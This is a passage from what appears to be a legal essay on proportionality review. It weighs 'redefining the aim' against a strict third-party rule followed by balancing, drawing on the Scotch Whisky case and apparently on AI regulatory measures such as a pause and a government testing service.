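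Redefining the aim is the least satisfactory of these techniques, because the court presents a decision about who should bear the burden as a finding about what works. In *Scotch Whisky*, the judges openly discussed moderate drinkers, but another court might say only that the alternative was less effective. Users and developers would then not know whose burden the court had given more weight.

The strict third-party rule works better, provided a court follows it with real balancing. Like dominance, it always leaves the legislature a lawful choice, and balancing can then handle lopsided cases such as the pause and the government testing service.
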